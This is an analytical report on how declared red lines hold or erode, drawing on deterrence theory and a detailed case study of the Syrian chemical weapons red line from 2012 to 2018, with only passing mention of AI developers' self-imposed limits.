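# How declared red lines eroded or held in diplomacy, climate policy and arms control, and what this implies for AI

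## What a declared red line is and how it can lose its force

A red line is a limit that someone announces in advance, with a stated or implied consequence for crossing it. This report calls the state, body or company that announces it the declarer. The phrase took on this meaning in the 1970s and has since largely replaced "a line in the sand". Governments have drawn red lines against chemical weapons, uranium enrichment, nuclear tests and global warming, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have drawn some for their own systems. Some declared lines have held for decades, while others have eroded, meaning that they lost their force. In many of these cases nobody ever admitted that anyone had crossed the line, so "broken" is often a poor word for what happened.

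### Threats, promises and shared targets

Most writing about red lines concerns threats. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, treats red lines as a form of coercive diplomacy in which a state or group of states specifies an act and warns another state that it may be punished for it. The target need not be an enemy. DW's *Political 'red lines'* (2024) recounts that in March 2024 US President Joe Biden called an Israeli ground offensive in the Gazan city of Rafah a red line. The year before, the European Union's foreign affairs chief had given China a similar warning about arming Russia.

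Deterrent threats aim to keep things as they are. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats that aim to change them, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. In his example, a driver who parks across a lane has done all he needs to do, and the other driver must decide whether to collide. To make a parked car move, a driver has to head towards it too fast to stop, which is much harder to arrange. Compellent lines therefore tend to come with deadlines, as Robinson and colleagues point out, and their success is easier to recognise. When a deterrent line isn't crossed, the reasons may have nothing to do with the threat, which complicates any list of red lines that "worked".

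A red line can also be a promise that binds the declarer. For example, a government may announce that it will conduct no more nuclear tests, or an AI developer may announce that it will stop work on a model that shows a specified capability. The declarer then also judges whether it has kept within the limit, unless it has given that job to someone else. The same theory covers both kinds of red line, at least in outline. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling listed self-discipline among his subjects, alongside criminal deterrence and threats of war.

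Another kind of red line is a collective target with no assigned enforcer. Governments agreed on the 1.5°C limit on global warming, but no court or state is responsible for punishing anyone if the world passes it. The only consequence is the damage from warming, which falls on people regardless of who caused it. Calling such a target a red line stretches the term somewhat, but people treat it as one, and it can erode like any other.

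The three kinds differ in who has a motive to cross the line. Under a threat, the target has the motive, and the declarer has to decide whether to resist. Under a promise, the organisation that is under pressure to cross the line is also the one that must refuse. Under a collective target, each member does best by leaving the effort to the others. Real cases mix these kinds. In an arms treaty, each side promises restraint and threatens to abandon it if the other side cheats.

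### Why a public line might hold

A declared red line can restrain people partly because of where it is drawn. A focal point is a place to draw a line that all sides recognise without explanation, an idea that goes back to Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960). His best-known example is poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War did not use against each other in battle. *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, from Isegoria, includes a passage that gives the reasoning. "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much and where, which enemies in the middle of a war have no good way to settle, while "no gas" raised none. A 1925 treaty had outlawed chemical agents in war, but Schelling did not think the treaty by itself explained the restraint. It gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to,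 and each kept it for fear of retaliation.

A red line can also draw its force from commitment. Schelling argued that the whole purpose of attaching honour and reputation to a commitment is to make it hard to leave on short notice. His example is Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held. In 1958 the US secretary of state could not simply announce that Quemoy was not worth a fight, because other governments would then have wondered which commitment the US would drop next. Troops can commit a government more reliably than speeches can. According to World Politics Review's *The Realist Prism*, the lines around Berlin in the Cold War and between the two Koreas held because American troops stood where any attack would hit them, which made a response almost automatic. On that view, a red line works best as notice of something the declarer has already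 decided to do.

The third support is domestic. Suppose a president says on television that she will send the navy if a rival seizes a certain island, the rival seizes it, and she does nothing. She may suffer political damage that she would have avoided by keeping quiet, which political scientists call an audience cost. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment each leader attacks, backs down or escalates, and the audience cost of backing down rises as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who is willing to let these costs rise shows the opponent that she probably means it, and once they are high enough she may be locked in, even over a stake that she would not have fought for at the start. In the model, visible military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun.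 The side with the larger audience costs is less likely to back down, and Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than autocracies. *Autocratic Audience Costs* qualifies that conclusion because leaders outside democracies also answer to domestic groups, if those groups can coordinate to punish them.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any evidence of audience costs. The few cases in which they did find them were ones where the public had wanted a hard line before any threat. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Leaders seldom make threats that leave them no way out, and voters care more about whether a policy turns out well than about whether it matches an earlier speech.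 However, if leaders fear audience costs, they will avoid the bluffs that would expose them to those costs, and historians will see no sign of them even though the fear is real. Snyder and Borghard acknowledge this difficulty, which is one reason they looked at how crises unfolded instead of counting outcomes. Their result still means that audience costs alone are a weak support for a red line.

### Four weaknesses in the line itself

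Those theories look at the declarer's resolve. The political scientist Dan Altman looked instead at the state that wants to get past the line without a war. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes a crisis as a contest between a challenger who looks for gains to take unilaterally and a defender who sets red lines to prevent it. The challenger uses the fait accompli, a change made without the defender's consent, which the defender must then accept or try to reverse. Altman identified four weaknesses that make a deterrent line vulnerable to this. A line may be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete, each to a greater or lesser degree, and a single line can have several of these weaknesses at once. He and Nicholas Miller later applied the theory to nuclear programmes.

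An arbitrary line is drawn at a point that nothing distinguishes from the points on either side. Suppose a state declares that it will tolerate at most 100 foreign soldiers in a border zone, and its opponent sends 105. The extra five soldiers are not worth a war, and neither are the next five. A limit of zero would have given the state a stronger reason to respond, because the difference between no soldiers and some is clearer than the difference between 100 and 105.

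A red line is imprecise when it is unclear which acts would cross it. *Evading Invasion*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, quotes US President Barack Obama's 2012 warning to Syria against "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which did not specify how many weapons would count as "a whole bunch". An opponent can act inside the doubtful area and claim afterwards that it did not cross the line. A line can be explicit, in the sense that a head of state announces it publicly, and still be imprecise. Sometimes the vagueness is deliberate. The Eisenhower administration let it be known that it might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether the attack looked like the start of one on Taiwan. A declarer can also be exact about the forbidden act but vague about the punishment, which gives an opponent much less to exploit than vagueness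 about the act.

A line is unverifiable if others cannot find out whether the opponent has crossed it. The opponent can then cross in secret or offer an innocent explanation, and the declarer must either punish on suspicion or do nothing. Weapons programmes lend themselves to innocent explanations. As Robinson and colleagues note, the ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, and a state can explain nearly every step towards a nuclear weapon as civilian work until late in the process.

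A red line is incomplete if it prohibits one way of reaching an outcome but not another. For example, a ban on plants that extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel does not stop a country from making bombs with enriched uranium. The opponent can get around such a line without breaking it or disputing its wording. Schelling described the "volunteers" whom communist governments sent to foreign wars as an effort to sneak under the fence without climbing over it.

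Fixing one weakness in a red line can create another. "No nuclear weapons" is about as clear as a focal point can be, but an opponent can easily hide the final assembly of a weapon, and has done most of the work by then. An earlier line, drawn at a certain quantity or grade of nuclear material, is easier to inspect but much more arbitrary.

Altman tested the theory on the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the Cuban missile crisis, and every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a gray area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. This proportion alone cannot establish the cause, since unclear borders are also where states are most likely to believe that the land is theirs. Lebovic (2016) raises a different objection in *Red Lines and Green Lights*. During the Cold War, American analysts argued at length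 about loopholes in arms-control agreements and gave too little attention to what the Soviet Union wanted, which determined whether a loophole mattered. Lebovic saw the same preference for measurable indicators in the debate over Iran. The two positions are compatible up to a point. A gap in a line matters only if someone wants to go through it, but a declarer who is unsure what the opponent wants has good reason to close the gap.

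Even a well-drawn line can fail. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warn that a public threat can provoke the target to resist, and that overly aggressive threats can reduce the incentive to comply. Every threat of punishment implies a promise not to punish those who stay behind the line, and a target that expects to suffer either way has little reason to stop.

### The routes of erosion

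A red line most plainly loses its force when an opponent openly crosses it and the threatened consequence does not follow. Often the declarer finds that carrying out the punishment would do it more harm than the offence did. No state goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, to use Schelling's example, so every commitment has some threshold below which it does not operate. The declarer may also have few punishments available. Robinson and colleagues observe that the UN Charter forbids most uses of force other than self-defence, that broad sanctions usually need the agreement of other states, and that the governments most likely to cross a line are often already under heavy sanctions. An opponent can anticipate these limits and discount the threat.

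A declarer who does not want to enforce a limit or admit as much may redefine it, keeping its name or number but changing its measure, baseline, deadline or meaning. After East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the United States argued that the wall had violated none of its essential rights. Schelling did not find this argument fully persuasive and thought the episode did some damage. Snyder and Borghard collect the usual excuses from earlier studies of crises. A leader may claim that the opponent's act was not of the type the threat covered or that a concession on another issue removed the need to respond, or may present a token gesture, such as an Olympic boycott, as the punishment. Each excuse may save a leader from embarrassment once, but The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that the declarer's credibility suffers gravely when the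 line keeps moving.

In salami slicing, a challenger leaves the line where it is and moves past it in steps too small for any one of them to trigger the consequence. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, which doesn't yet count as being "in" the water. Then he stands up, which gets no more of him wet, and starts wading without going any deeper. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Between states, the early steps often take the form of accidents. For example, a patrol strays over a border, and its government apologises if anyone objects and sends a larger patrol if nobody does.

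*Salami Tactics (2021)* models the tactic as a two-stage game in which one state either takes a slice or leaves things alone, and its rival then retaliates or accepts. The rival should accept if retaliating would hurt it more than losing the present and future influence it could expect to save. The first state therefore keeps each slice small and hard to reverse, and insists that it will be the last, so that the rival gives little weight to future losses. The method is most appealing when retaliation would be damaging, the slice is easy to take and more slices are within reach. States resisting an aggressor can use it too, and The Insider describes Ukraine and the NATO countries as having done so against Russia's red lines since 2022.

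Salami tactics have limits, however. Since 1918, there have been only a handful of cases in which one state repeatedly seized territory from another in peacetime. A state that expects more slices to follow the first will take the later losses into account and may retaliate at once. Schelling added that a state that cannot defend every detail of a commitment may benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, because the other side then cannot tell which small step will provoke a response.

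Sometimes a legislature writes the consequence into law, so that it follows unless an official intervenes by waiver or certification. An official who issues a waiver concedes that the other side has passed the limit, or may have, but suspends the penalty for some larger reason. In a favourable certification, the official formally states that the other side has not passed the limit. A waiver leaves an honest record but also a precedent for leniency. A false certification does more harm, because it puts a false statement in place of the factual finding required by law.

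The last way a red line can lose its force is by formally lapsing, when a treaty expires or a party gives notice and withdraws under a clause that allows it. The limit then ends without anyone breaking a promise. A party that would hesitate to violate a limit may find it easy to let it expire, particularly when renewal needs the consent of a hostile parliament or a rival government.

### How to tell erosion from justified revision

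Some changes to a limit are improvements, because a limit that is never revised will eventually fall behind the evidence. Suppose a health agency caps a solvent in drinking water at 10 units, and every town's supply is at about 2. If toxicologists discover harm at 5 and the agency lowers the cap to 4, that is an improvement. The limit erodes if supplies instead climb to 9, the water companies ask for relief, and the agency raises the cap to 15 because filters are expensive. Keeping the cap at 10 but applying it to the year's average reading instead of the highest would have much the same effect and attract less notice.

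Four questions distinguish these cases: whether the change came before or after the limit came near, whether it loosened or tightened the limit, who made it, and what new evidence it was based on. Timing matters because a distant limit doesn't yet constrain anyone, so there is less reason to suspect the motive for changing it. Direction matters because the pressure is nearly always to loosen a limit, although a declarer can also tighten a number for some remote date while dropping the one that was about to bind. Who made the change matters most for promises, where the party that wants relief may also be the one that grants it. With a collective target, all the parties may agree to a change and gain from it, so their unanimity proves less than it would in a dispute between rivals.

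The answers will not always agree. People study a limit most closely as it comes near, so knowledge often improves then, and loosening the limit late can be right. In such cases the judgment has to rest mainly on the evidence. Evidence that the harm begins at a higher level than anyone thought is a reason to move the limit, while evidence that the limit will be expensive to keep is a reason to expect pressure on it. The agency that raised its cap to 15 had learned only that the cap would be expensive to keep.

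## The Syrian chemical weapons red line, 2012 to 2014

By August 2012, Syria was 17 months into a revolt that had become a civil war, and President Bashar al-Assad's government held large stocks of mustard agent and the nerve agents sarin and VX. On 23 July, its Foreign Ministry spokesman had made remarks that outsiders widely took as the first admission that the stocks existed, according to the Arms Control Association. The US military had reportedly completed initial plans to secure the weapons if the government collapsed. Western officials feared both that Assad's army would use them and that someone else would get hold of them.

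### An answer to a reporter

Obama announced the red line at a press briefing on 20 August 2012. According to the White House transcript, the press secretary introduced him as a "surprise guest", and much of the session was about the election campaign. The last reporter asked whether he envisaged using the military in Syria, if only to keep the chemical weapons safe, and whether he was confident that they were safe. Obama replied that he had not ordered military engagement, but that moving or using "a whole bunch" of these weapons would cross a red line and "change my calculus". When the reporter pressed him about the safety of the stocks, he restated the line without "a whole bunch" and added that there would be "enormous consequences".

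The first version committed Obama to very little, because he had named neither a quantity nor a punishment, and a president can change his calculus and still decide to do nothing. The second version was harder to back out of, since few people would call a diplomatic protest an enormous consequence. Journalists took his words as a threat of force. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) reported that using or moving the weapons would be a red line for US military intervention, which went further than anything Obama had said.

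The policy behind the line seems to have been planned, though the wording probably was not. Obama told the reporters that his government had contingency plans and had already warned every player in the region. But he was answering a question at an unscheduled appearance, and his officials soon had to narrow what he had said. According to The World's *Obama administration draws bright red line, warns Syria against using, moving WMDs* (2013), they did not object to Syria moving the weapons to secure them and were worried only about large movements that would expose the stocks to capture. A drafted statement would presumably have included that exception.

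The threat also had to work through deterrence alone. *Syria and Chemical Weapons* (2018), a chronology by CBW Events, records a Pentagon briefing in January 2013 at which General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, judged it almost impossible to stop a chemical attack in advance, because American forces would have had to see the preparations as they happened. Dempsey thought the president's warning had some deterrent value, but that the United States could only react if Assad decided to use the weapons. On the same day, the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told the House of Commons that the American warnings might have inhibited the use of chemical weapons for the time being.

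### The small attacks of early 2013

Reports of chemical attacks were already circulating by then and multiplied in the spring. The most disputed one came from Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, on 19 March 2013. Syria told the United Nations that rebels had fired a rocket that landed about 300 metres from an army position and killed 25 people. Rebel commanders, and later the United States, blamed the government. Syria asked the UN to investigate this incident, and Britain and France asked it to look at others as well.

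The argument over scope kept the inspectors out for months. According to the UN mission's final report, transmitted in *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2013), an advance team waited in Cyprus from 7 April to 12 May without getting into Syria. Member states eventually reported 16 incidents, and the mission had enough credible information to investigate seven of them. It concluded that chemical weapons had been used on a small scale at Khan al-Asal in March and at Saraqueb in April, but its mandate did not allow it to determine who had used them.

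On 25 April the White House told Congress that US intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the Syrian government had used sarin on a small scale. Reporters asked whether Assad had crossed the red line. In the White House's *Background Conference Call by White House Official on Syria*, an unnamed official answered that the line was the use of chemical weapons or their transfer to terrorist groups. This was stricter than the August version because it did not require "a whole bunch", but looser because moving the weapons inside Syria no longer counted. The official also said that intelligence assessments were not enough, and that the line would apply "when we firmly establish" that Syria had used the weapons. The blood and tissue evidence, for example, had no clear chain of custody, so analysts could not confirm how the victims had come into contact with sarin.

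That condition moved the trigger from Assad's act to Washington's own finding, and Washington controlled how quickly it reached that finding. The administration, which would otherwise have had to act, redefined the limit just as it came near. Senator John McCain, who favoured intervention, said the administration had worded its letter to give the president "an out", as The Christian Science Monitor's *White House all but sure Syria used chemical weapons* reported. However, the administration had a respectable reason for caution. Ten years earlier the United States had invaded Iraq on faulty intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, and the official referred to that experience directly. One reporter asked whether anyone could meet such a standard of proof during a civil war, and another asked whether the delay would encourage Assad to go further. The official replied that the United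 States was watching very closely.

The evidence met the administration's standard within two months. *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes*, issued on 13 June 2013, reported that the agencies now had high confidence that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons, including sarin, several times in the past year. The agencies estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, in a war that had killed more than 90,000. Rhodes recalled that the president had said the use of chemical weapons would change his calculus, "and it has". The change was more non-lethal aid to the civilian opposition and more assistance to the rebels' Supreme Military Council. According to PBS's *U.S. Says Assad Regime Has Used Chemical Weapons*, White House officials described the assistance to the council as new military support but gave no details.

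Obama had therefore kept his literal promise of August 2012 by reconsidering his policy, though he decided only to do somewhat more of what he was already doing. But the June finding weakens the defence that he was only waiting for proof, because he still did not use force once he had it. The Syrian government could reasonably have concluded that small attacks would bring few consequences.

### Ghouta

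In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit several suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. UN inspectors were already in the city to investigate the earlier incidents. In under three hours, three hospitals took in about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve agent poisoning, according to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

Estimates of the death toll differed by a factor of about five. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* gave a preliminary figure of 1,429, including at least 426 children. The British prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that at least 350 people had died, close to MSF's count of patient deaths at those three hospitals. French intelligence counted 281 from video footage. Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2013) put the number only in the hundreds. The hospital and video counts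 are minimums, since many victims will have died at home or off camera. The American total may be closer to the truth, but the administration did not explain how its analysts reached such an exact number. By any of these counts, more people died that morning than in all the earlier attacks that US intelligence had detected.

The evidence against the Syrian government was strong. US satellites had detected rocket launches from government-controlled territory about 90 minutes before the first reports of a chemical attack, and American agencies had intercepted a senior official confirming the use of the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* reported that the rockets appeared to be of types that only government forces were known to have. Russia, Assad's main ally on the Security Council, blamed the rebels. The UN mission found "clear and convincing"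 evidence, as quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), that chemical weapons had been used on a relatively large scale. But it could not name the culprit, which left room to dispute who was responsible.

Ghouta fits the pattern of salami slicing, but there was a simpler motive for the attack than a deliberate campaign. According to the American assessment, Assad's army had failed to clear these suburbs with nearly all its conventional weapons and was treating gas as another way to break the stalemate. British intelligence counted at least 14 earlier, smaller attacks. When an MP asked Cameron during the Commons debate why he had waited until then to act, he answered that he could hardly be accused both of rushing and of having sat through 14 attacks. The muted response to those attacks may have made the decision to use gas at Ghouta easier without having caused it.

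### The vote in London

By the last week of August, US destroyers armed with cruise missiles were in the eastern Mediterranean, and many people expected a strike within days. Obama wanted allies to take part. Cameron was willing and recalled Parliament from its summer break for a debate on 29 August.

The motion he put forward accepted that a humanitarian response might require military action, but it would not have authorised an attack. It required the UN inspectors to report first, called for every effort to get a Security Council resolution, and promised a second Commons vote before any direct British involvement, according to Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013). Labour, the main opposition party, proposed an amendment that also required a Security Council vote on the inspectors' evidence, "compelling" evidence of Assad's responsibility, and a time limit on any action.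 Although both sides agreed on most of the substance, the House rejected the amendment by 332 votes to 220 and then the motion by 285 to 272, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013).

Iraq dominated the debate. Cameron told MPs that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion, and insisted that he was asking them to make a judgment, not to trust secret intelligence. Several MPs suspected that the government would use a yes vote as cover for joining an American attack that weekend, and pressed ministers about the use of British bases. Labour's closing speaker raised a legal difficulty that affects any red line of this kind. He argued that an attack meant to punish Assad would have no basis in international law, and that only one meant to protect Syrians could be legal. The government's lawyers relied on the same distinction, so Britain could join in enforcing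 Obama's line only by describing the operation as a way to protect Syrians.

The vote was only on whether to hold another vote. Cameron was not legally bound by the result, since British governments can order military action without Parliament's consent. But when the Labour leader asked him for an assurance that he would not act without that consent, Cameron gave it at once, saying that Parliament did not want to see British military action and "I get that". As a result, Britain, America's closest ally, did not take part in the operation.

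### The turn to Congress

Two days later Obama surprised most of Washington by announcing that the United States should strike Syria, but that he would ask Congress first. He believed he had the authority to act without Congress but thought the country would be stronger with its approval (Good Morning America, *President Obama Seeks Congressional Approval Syria Action*, 2013). Congress was not due back until 9 September. On 3 September he told congressional leaders that he had a draft authorisation ready and wanted hearings and a prompt vote, according to a White House transcript (2013). The next day the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 10 to 7 for a version that set a time limit and banned ground troops in combat. Neither the full Senate nor the House voted on it.

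Secretary of State John Kerry later said that he could not tell whether a different result in London would have changed the president's decision. The decision altered the threat Assad faced. After 31 August he had to guess what several hundred legislators would do, rather than one man, and many of them were hearing from voters who opposed a strike. By this stage audience costs should have been locking Obama into carrying out his threat, but the public opposed a strike, and a vote in Congress might release him from the threat without his having to withdraw it.

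Obama also began to describe the line as someone else's. "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line," he said in Stockholm on 4 September, in remarks carried by SermonAudio's *Obama’s Surprise Press Conference Statement*. He was referring to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons outright and whose members governed 98 percent of the world's people. He also argued that the credibility of Congress and the international community was at stake, not his own. Legal Insurrection's *Two Red Lines* (2013) notes this argument and sets his words beside those of August 2012.

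This was partly true. The taboo on gas is far older than Obama's presidency, and Syria had accepted the 1925 ban on its use in war. But Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and neither treaty obliges any state to attack a violator. Obama himself added the threat of "enormous consequences" to an international norm that nobody had been assigned to enforce.

### From Kerry's remark to Resolution 2118

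On 9 September, with Congress returning and newspaper counts suggesting that the House would vote no, Kerry held a press conference with Hague in London. A CBS reporter asked whether Assad could do anything to stop an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within the next week, but "he isn't about to do it, and it can't be done, obviously". He also reassured the public that the planned strike would be an "unbelievably small, limited kind of effort". Both remarks appear in the transcript, Vote Smart's *Remarks with United Kingdom Foreign Secretary Hague*. The Hindu reported that the State Department quickly described his answer about handing over the weapons as a rhetorical argument.

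Within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, publicly urged Syria to put its chemical weapons under international control, and his Syrian counterpart, who was in Moscow, welcomed the idea. Obama and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had discussed something similar at a summit in St Petersburg a few days earlier, but Kerry's answer and the hasty clarification make it unlikely that Washington was waiting to reveal a worked-out plan. On 10 September Obama asked the leaders of Congress to postpone their votes.

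The demand on Assad had now changed from deterrence to compellence. He had to give up weapons he had only recently admitted owning, by a deadline and under inspection.

Kerry and Lavrov agreed on terms in Geneva on 14 September, the day Syria formally applied to join the convention. Churkin and Power (2013) sent the text to the UN in *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives*. Syria had a week to list its agents, munitions and sites, and inspectors would have an "immediate and unfettered" right to visit any place in the country. Syria was to destroy its production and mixing equipment by November. All its chemical weapons material was to be gone by mid-2014, with as much as possible destroyed abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention from The Hague, was responsible for the work.

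On 27 September, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which made these obligations binding. Negotiators had argued hardest over what would happen if Syria cheated. *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (United Nations, 2013) gives the full text, in which the Council decides "to impose measures under Chapter VII" of the UN Charter if Syria does not comply or if chemical weapons are used there again. Chapter VII allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force. Kerry told the Council that non-compliance would have consequences. Lavrov said at the same meeting that the resolution had not been passed under Chapter VII and did not allow coercive measures, and that any violation would have to be proved 100 percent.

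The two statements were less contradictory than they sounded. The resolution promised measures but named none, so the Council would have to vote again to choose them, and Russia, Assad's main ally, could veto that vote. The new line was much more precise than Obama's because it covered any use of chemical weapons by anyone. It also came with inspectors, but the consequence for crossing it now depended on Russia's consent.

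### Removing the stockpile

In January 2013 the head of the OPCW estimated that Syria held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. Syria later declared about 1,300 tonnes of agents and ingredients. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria says it oversaw the operation from 16 October 2013 to 30 September 2014. Syria met the early deadlines but missed the later ones.

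| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First list of weapons and sites | One week from 14 September 2013 | Syria submitted it on 19 September |
| Start of inspections | 1 October 2013 | Inspectors arrived on 1 October |
| Destruction of production, mixing and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | The OPCW announced completion on 31 October |
| Removal of the most dangerous chemicals | 31 December 2013 | The first shipment left on 7 January 2014 |
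| Removal of the other chemicals due to go abroad | 5 February 2014 | The last shipment left on 23 June 2014 |
| Elimination of all material and equipment | 30 June 2014 | Work on chemicals abroad and on production sites continued after the deadline |

Syria blamed the delays on fighting along the roads to the port of Latakia, while American officials accused it of stalling. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals away. The US vessel *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, finishing in August 2014, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest.

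These numbers cover only what Syria had declared. Inspectors could confirm that everything on the list was gone, but they had much more difficulty establishing that the list was complete. They had the right to inspect undeclared sites, but they needed to know where to look. OPCW staff found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration early on, and in April 2014 the organisation set up a separate team to pursue them. Syria then amended its declaration, adding among other things a facility that had produced the poison ricin. In September 2014, as the joint mission was closing, the US ambassador to the UN, Samantha Power, spoke publicly of discrepancies and omissions. By then there were also reports of attacks with chlorine, an industrial chemical that Syria could lawfully keep.

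### Whether the threat failed or succeeded

Many critics hold that Obama abandoned his red line. They can point out that he responded to small attacks only with extra aid for the rebels, and that he later said the world had set the line, not him. He also announced a strike but never carried it out, so Assad's government faced no military retaliation for the deaths at Ghouta. Kerry's offhand answer suggests that disarmament was not the plan all along. On this view, Obama accepted a way out that Russia offered when he was about to lose a vote.

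Obama's defenders reply that the threat achieved more than the strike could have. Kerry himself said the strike would be small, intended to reduce Assad's ability to deliver chemical weapons and not to change the course of the war. Missiles could have hit aircraft, launchers and headquarters, but bombing the stores risked spreading the chemicals to people nearby, so most of the arsenal would have survived. The negotiated deal removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and brought Syria into a treaty it had refused for two decades. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that the weapons had become a liability to Assad, because he could now avoid a strike only by giving them up.

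The timing partly supports this account. Syria had shown no interest in disarming before August 2013 and agreed to it within days of facing an attack, which is hard to explain without the threat. But Assad may not have thought he was giving up much. Gas had caused a small fraction of the war's deaths, and his air force and artillery remained untouched. Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council that the plan was "not a license to kill with conventional weapons". Assad may have been willing to trade the arsenal to keep American missiles out of the war, and Syria's incomplete declaration suggests that he did not intend to give up all of it.

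Much of the disagreement comes from judging two threats as if they were one. The threat of August 2012 was meant to prevent the use of chemical weapons, and it failed at Ghouta, if not several months earlier. The threat of September 2013, at first meant to justify a limited punishment, produced a disarmament agreement that almost nobody in Washington had expected. That agreement doesn't make the first threat a success, and it owed a good deal to luck. Russia made its offer before Congress voted. If the House had voted against a strike a week earlier, Lavrov would have had much less reason to make the offer.

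## Syria after the deal, and whether the retreat cost credibility

The 2013 agreement removed Syria's declared stockpile but did not end chemical warfare there. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Luetkefend 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98 percent of them to Assad's forces and the rest to the Islamic State group. The study found a lull after the Ghouta crisis, but about 90 percent of the attacks it counted, or some 300, came after August 2013.

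### Why chlorine fell outside the line in practice

Improvised chlorine bombs accounted for at least 89 percent of the attacks in Schneider and Luetkefend's count. Chlorine is far less deadly than sarin, and every country uses it to treat water. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, so countries may keep chlorine for water treatment but may not put it in barrel bombs.

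The ban covered chlorine on paper, but the 2013–14 removal operation could not take away a chemical that Syria was entitled to keep. Assad's forces could go on gassing people without using anything on the list that inspectors had checked. In Altman's terms, the disarmament deal was incomplete. It was also hard to verify for chlorine, which disperses quickly and leaves few distinctive traces.

When reporters at Camp David asked Obama about the chlorine bombs in May 2015, he replied that chlorine "historically has not been listed as a chemical weapon", though using it this way could be prohibited (Council on Foreign Relations, *Chemical Warfare in Syria Continues, Unpunished*). Rudaw's *Obama not drawing new red line on Syria chemical weapons use* reported that he didn't threaten force and spoke of working with Assad's patrons, such as Russia, to stop the attacks. He also defended his 2013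 decision, saying that the United States had been ready to act and held back "because Assad gave up his chemical weapons" (Washington Times, 2015). If that was the reason, new chemical attacks should have reopened the question of force. Obama was right that chlorine hadn't been listed, but the convention doesn't depend on lists, and his remark helped his administration treat chlorine as a lesser problem.

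The Security Council also failed to enforce its warning. In March 2015 it passed a resolution that repeated the warning in Resolution 2118 and named chlorine. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to impose sanctions.

### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 4 April 2017, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals left Syria, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in the north-west. Donald Trump, who had been president for less than three months, responded without asking Congress for approval. On 7 April, two American destroyers fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base that US officials said the attacking aircraft had taken off from.

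A year later, a chlorine attack on Douma, near Damascus, brought a second American response (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). This time Britain and France took part, and the three countries struck three sites they linked to the chemical weapons programme. The British prime minister, Theresa May, did not seek the House of Commons' approval beforehand.

Trump had therefore carried out the kind of punishment that Obama had threatened, but chemical attacks continued. The 2017 strike may have discouraged the use of sarin, since international investigators have not attributed any later sarin attack to Assad's government, but it did not stop the use of chlorine. In February 2018 a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib and injured about a dozen people. The United States did not respond to that attack, though it did respond two months later when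 the Douma attack killed 43 people.

In practice, Washington seems to have enforced a limit only on chemical attacks that killed dozens of people at once, whatever its officials said about chemical weapons in general. No obvious number of deaths marked that limit, and a commander could stay below it by using less gas at a time. Even the punishment for crossing it may have seemed acceptable in return for military gains. Schneider and Luetkefend found that the chemical attacks were closely tied to the army's conventional campaign, and the rebels in Douma agreed to leave the day after the attack there.

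### The watchdog's penalty

The OPCW cannot authorise force, and for years it could not formally name a culprit by itself. A joint investigation with the UN was responsible for identifying culprits until November 2017, when its mandate ended after Russia vetoed an extension. In June 2018 the convention's members voted to set up an Investigation and Identification Team within the OPCW, where no state has a veto.

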